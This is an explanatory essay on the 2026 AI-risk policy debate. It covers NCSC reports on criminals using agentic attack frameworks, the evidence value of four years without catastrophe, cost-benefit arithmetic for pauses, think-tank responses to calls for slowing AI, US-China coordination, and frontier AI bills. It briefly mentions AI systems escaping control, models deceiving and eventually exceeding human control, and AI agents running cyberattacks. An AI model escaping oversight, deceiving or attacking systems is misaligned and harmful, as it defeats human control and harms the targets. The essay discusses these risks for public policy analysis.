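The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Security professionals originally built such tools to test their clients' defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. The frameworks are faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, and they search more thoroughly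 and learn immediately from failed attempts.

None of the weaknesses the agents exploit are new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier. These observations match an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of threat.

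An attack that is "not novel" can still do more harm when it is repeated on a larger scale. Suppose an attacker can probe 100 organisations a month, and one in 100 has left a password exposed, so the attacker finds one victim a month. With software that probes 10,000 a month, the same attacker finds 100 victims using the same method. Robodebt did its damage in much the same way, by repeating one simple operation on a huge number of people.

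Even large-scale attacks would amount to a global catastrophe only if they disabled services that millions of people depend on, in many places at once and for long enough that repairs couldn't keep up. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC says that AI also helps people find and fix flaws more quickly than ever, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a colleague of his expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

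The NCSC's report also describes criminals with cheap tools and says little about what the best models could do. About a week later, in early December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two assessments are compatible because the first covers what attackers have done so far and the second covers what better models make possible. Both are mainly about misuse. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of hostile groups' work but probably not their goals.

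### Four years without a catastrophe

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has followed. Sceptics can fairly count this against anyone who expected one by now, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 0.02% chance of catastrophe each year. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 92% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower. Four such years should therefore raise the reader's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 52%.

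Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which hardly anyone believes. MIRI's researchers expect catastrophe from systems far more capable than people, and no such system exists. Both their theory and the theory that AI will never be dangerous predict that today's models will not kill everyone, so humanity's survival so far is not evidence for one over the other.

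The lack of evidence is a problem for proponents as well. A theory that predicts nothing unusual until the last day would be impossible to check, and people would rightly distrust it. The useful observations are earlier ones, such as whether escapes by AI systems become more frequent, how much damage each one does and how long people take to stop it. Past experience is more informative about misuse, because criminals already have capable models. But attacks with biological weapons were rare before AI, so a few years without a major one would be normal even if AI had made them much easier.

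People can also be slow to notice harm that has already begun. On 3 November 2026, British officials were warning of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

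## What the risk would justify: pauses, regulation and competition with China

Most of the institutes that accept some risk of an AI catastrophe still oppose a pause. Their reasons are roughly that it could do more harm than it prevents, or fail if other countries ignore it. They want governments to do something, but they disagree about how much of AI's benefit is worth giving up.

### Taking the risk seriously without stopping AI

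ITIF gave sceptical evidence to the US Senate in December 2023. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* compared the fear of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists had encouraged the fear about the collider, and a 2001 paper suggested that such machines would be "black hole factories" if space has more than three dimensions. The collider started up in 2008 and did no harm, and Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been misguided.

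Physicists had a better reason for confidence than earlier false alarms, however. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying it. This is a useful example of a convincing safety argument, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

Omaar conceded that some experts warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), others dismiss the warnings, and policymakers "are unable to know which group is right about the future". She thought policymakers would therefore have to prepare for the risk. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would design tests for AGI, watch for its arrival, take reports from whistleblowers and have a response plan ready.

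Such tests would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI's leaders and the head of Nvidia spoke publicly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But an institute that looked only for AGI could miss earlier dangers, such as AI helping someone engineer a disease.

Michael Frank, who wrote the 2023 CSIS paper, was more open to regulation. He argued that even a small existential risk deserves attention, noting that NASA spends $150 million a year looking for large asteroids. He wanted lawmakers to start with existential risk, partly because both parties cared about it and partly because starting with the worst harms would keep the rules narrow. He also warned against rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

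Frank admitted that there were few mature ideas for limiting extinction risk, and his own were modest. He suggested that large companies might have to appoint a chief AI safety officer and that staff working on the most advanced systems might need safety certificates. Chatbots might also have to limit the length of conversations, as Microsoft's Bing already did; such a limit would not restrain a swarm of agents that communicate mostly with one another.

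The NASA comparison supports cheap precautions much better than expensive ones. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. That is roughly $800 billion, or about 5,000 times what NASA spends on asteroids. A slowdown would put far more money at stake than building a telescope does, even though it wouldn't destroy all that value.

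In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer writes that shutting AI down makes sense "only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". He thinks people do care and shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He favours safety research because it would also reduce smaller harms that are more certain to occur.

Vermeer's "only if" is too strong, since a person can value the benefits highly and still think the danger outweighs them. Whether it does depends on the size of each, which Vermeer doesn't compare. His argument is also about a shutdown, and it has less force against a slowdown that would delay the benefits by some months.

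ITIF applied a similar test to AI policy as a whole in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), assessing whether each of 28 common worries is unique to AI and what response it needs. It concluded that some require immediate regulation but many do not, and that only a few require rules written specifically for AI.

### Acting before proof

Proponents reply that waiting for proof is a mistake when the harm is irreversible. They argue that a government can lift unnecessary restrictions on AI later, having lost some years of benefits, but may be unable to correct the mistake of acting too late.

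Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add that institutions able to govern very powerful AI take years to build, so society can't wait until such AI exists to start building them. Suppose a regulator needs four years to hire experts and learn its job, and clear warning signs appear two years before the danger. A government that waits for the signs will be two years late. Winter and Bullock address readers who think such AI is possible, and don't try to prove that it is coming. They argue for keeping as many choices open as possible.

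This is a strong argument for preparing but a weaker one for pausing. A government can train inspectors fairly cheaply and let them go if they turn out to be unnecessary. A pause of several years is much more expensive, and part of the harm it does is also irreversible, because people can die before a delayed cure arrives.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a one-year pause delayed a complete cure by a year, about 10 million more people would die, or one in 800 of those now alive. Counting only people now alive, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points to be worthwhile. For someone who puts that chance at 5%, the pause would have to reduce it by at least a fortieth. That seems a modest requirement, although this rough calculation ignores AI's other benefits and all future generations.

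MIRI's researchers propose that governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, and then agree on an international halt. They consider the other likely paths unacceptably dangerous, including light regulation and a race led by the US government. Someone who opposes a halt could still support building the off switch, because having one doesn't commit anyone to using it.

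### When is a measure worth its cost?

Economists would put the question as a sum. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that chance that a measure removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the catastrophe would destroy everything people value, and call that loss 100. A slowdown costs 0.5, or half a per cent of everything, and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worthwhile if *p* × 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5, which means that *p* must be above 5%. Other measures have very different thresholds. All of the numbers here are invented:

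| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Outside audits | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Slowdown | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Long halt that every country obeys | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Long halt that rivals ignore | 10 | 5% | Never |

Someone who puts the risk at 3% should accept the reports and audits but reject the slowdown. Someone who puts it at 30% should support a halt, but only if other countries will also obey it. No probability is high enough to justify the measure in the last row, because *p* would have to be 200%.

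The 5% threshold happens to match the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so with these numbers the typical respondent would be undecided about a slowdown. But the threshold depends just as much on *r*, the share of the risk a slowdown would remove, which nobody has measured. If that share were a twentieth instead of a tenth, the threshold would double to 10%.

The disagreements concern different terms in the formula. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation mainly disputes *p*, and Vermeer thinks proponents neglect *C*. R Street's claim that pauses are futile concerns *r*, so a better estimate of the chance of catastrophe would do little to change its position.

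The threshold falls as *L* grows, which becomes a problem when *L* has no limit. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the slowdown is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%. At a million, the threshold is 0.0005%. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, any risk above zero justifies both the slowdown and the long halt.

Critics compare this to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they give up in this life. A standard objection is that the same reasoning supports every religion that promises infinite happiness, including ones that forbid each other. An unlimited *L* creates the same problem, because a slowdown might prevent a catastrophe but might also cause one by leaving the lead to a less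 careful developer. The expected loss is then unlimited with or without a slowdown, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

Many proponents don't need to assume an unlimited loss, however. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is well above the 5% threshold with *L* fixed at 100, so neither the comparison with Pascal nor the objection to longtermism affects it.

### The institutes answer Amodei

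In September 2026 the institutes responded to Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, was the most opposed. Besides rejecting the 10% estimate, he argued that progress can make AI safer, because more capable models could help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards and understand how other models work. Keeping AI weaker would keep these tools weaker too. He also wanted a national programme to use AI for cyber defence.

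Anthropic's own results support part of this, since its AI agents found better ways to reduce deception in small models than human researchers had. But during a slowdown, safety researchers would still have existing models to study, and the next generation, which would bring new dangers along with better tools, would be delayed. Castro is right if weak tools hold back safety work more than a lack of time to study existing models does.

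*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, calls time "the commodity in shortest supply" and accepts that AI models may soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments start discussing a slowdown within weeks.

In *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute in Washington, put the threat from the most advanced AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting. It was less hopeful about the result in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), although the full headline continues "Don't count them out either."

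Brookings published a range of views. In July 2025, the question there was how much attention the threat deserves. In its September 2026 collection, scholars discussed which regulations were needed to prevent AI's dangers. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, gave the firmest answer. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he wanted to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

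On China, Brookings' experts questioned the usual picture of a race. In a June 2026 podcast from Brookings, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed why the two countries have chosen different AI strategies. If the countries have different goals, a slowdown in one part of AI research need not hand victory to the other side. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, also joined the debate over whether events justified the alarm, with *Is AI really getting out of control?*

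At CFR, Martin explained why the companies spoke of pacing rather than a pause. He described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. On that view, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but slowing development a little might give people time to put safeguards in place.

Martin also wrote that if models are more capable than the people who train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. That isn't true by definition, because authority and ability are different things. A company's owners, for example, can dismiss engineers who know far more than they do. The two sides dispute whether such authority would still work with a superintelligence.

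*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Q&A with two Carnegie Endowment experts (Leicht and Singer 2026), was closer to Amodei's position. Both thought that AI was advancing faster than government oversight and the companies' own safety measures. Leicht said that to slow down, the industry would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, such as a limit on capabilities or computing power. It would also need a way to check compliance. The government would then have to back the plan, remove legal barriers to cooperation and bind any company that refused to join.

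Leicht saw little sign of that last condition being met. Trump had indicated he wasn't interested, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Leicht also mentioned an argument that the president could use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop companies from coordinating a slowdown.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Before Amodei's essay, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone.

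In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they cooperated. In an invented example, two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

A government can fix this for companies in its own country by fining them for racing. Suppose the fine is 2 points. If the other company slows down, a company now gets 2 points for racing and 3 for slowing down. If the other company races, it gets 0 for racing and 1 for slowing down. Each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

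No government can fine another great power in the same way. The Internet Governance Project (2026) made this objection in June, after Anthropic revived the idea of a pause. It argued that states would have a strong incentive to cheat, that countries keeping to the agreement couldn't force a powerful one to comply, and that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

The argument assumes that racing is still attractive when the other side slows down, which a government that believes the warnings may doubt. If the danger cuts the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2.5, a country does best by slowing down when its rival does and racing when its rival races. Neither country then has to punish cheating, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing. Anthropic had proposed something like this, which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai read as a joint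 pause, subject to verification, that would need both American and Chinese laboratories to take part.

Fortune (2026) reported that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, with inspections and limits on both sides. Compliance would be hard to verify. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but inspectors would also have to know whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an old one. Scott Singer of Carnegie calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

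The surveillance objection is therefore a reason to find out how little inspection would be enough. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, has recommended that the United States and China use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither country would have to slow its AI development before it knew whether verification works.

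### Would China slow down too?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summarized the argument from competition on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson said a week later that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge.

China's first reaction seemed to prove them right. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

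That suspicion has some basis. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that tighter export controls, along with measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It said this lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Officials in Beijing might therefore see a later request for restraint as part of the same plan.

A lead gives a country room to slow down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and drops to half speed while China continues at full speed. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so China catches up after a year. With a 24-month lead, that would take four years. The United States could therefore slow down alone for a short time, but only if Americans were willing to give up their lead for the sake of safety, which they might find harder the more they had sacrificed to get it.

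This arithmetic assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. US officials accuse Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means using those models' answers to train their own. If the accusation is correct, slower progress in the United States would slow China too, and the American lead would last longer.

The American Enterprise Institute article made Chinese restraint a condition of any slowdown. Other writers think the race is partly a misunderstanding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects the claim that China wins if America slows down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing back to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It reports evidence that Americans have misread China's priorities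 and that the idea of a race has damaged cooperation. Even if that is right, the two governments can still create a real race by acting on the mistaken belief that they are in one.

The Center for American Progress made the best case for trying to cooperate with China anyway. It argued that cooperation requires shared interests but not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country would threaten that, whoever had built it. The center noted that Xi Jinping had recently called for AI to stay "always under human control". It also noted that the US government already restricted its own companies' models more than Chinese ones. The government had kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, while exempting Chinese open models from its unpublished release rules.

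They proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition
- a working group on slowing AI, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control
- a statement from the two presidents about loss of control

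The fourth proposal is the most interesting because it could help even if China gave nothing in return. If American researchers publish a better way to control AI and Chinese developers use it, Americans are safer too. But some research on control also makes models more useful, and so more competitive.

Experts interviewed by Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, expected no agreement to slow down, and Trump and Xi didn't announce one. But after their September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is close to the red phone. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't say what they were, according to Catherine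 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

### Promises, laws and bills

The US government's main domestic response was a voluntary accord, which several AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Frank had suggested something similar at CSIS three years earlier, but he wanted Congress to require it.

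Institutes disagreed over whether voluntary commitments are enough. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary accord between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that self-regulation needs the support of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, had reached a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026).

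The companies' record supports the critics. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Such a commitment does little to restrain a company that can change the danger level as its systems approach it. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, but anyone can check its finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

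Some companies also want outside rules. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, and that OpenAI supported a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The details of state laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The details of the federal proposals come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* and, for the ban, from a November 2026 article in *Reason*.

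| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Requires published safety plans and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |
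| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Creates a regulator that could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal bill | Outlaws superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development |

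Someone who thinks the risk is fairly low can still support the state laws, because reports and audits burden developers much less than a slowdown would. The laws also partly address Frank's concern that regulation protects established companies. New York's, for instance, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors don't have to comply.

Vermeer's argument about lost benefits applies most directly to the proposed ban on superintelligence, which MIRI's argument supports. The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei asked for, since it would let the government limit the pace of progress without stopping it. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers.
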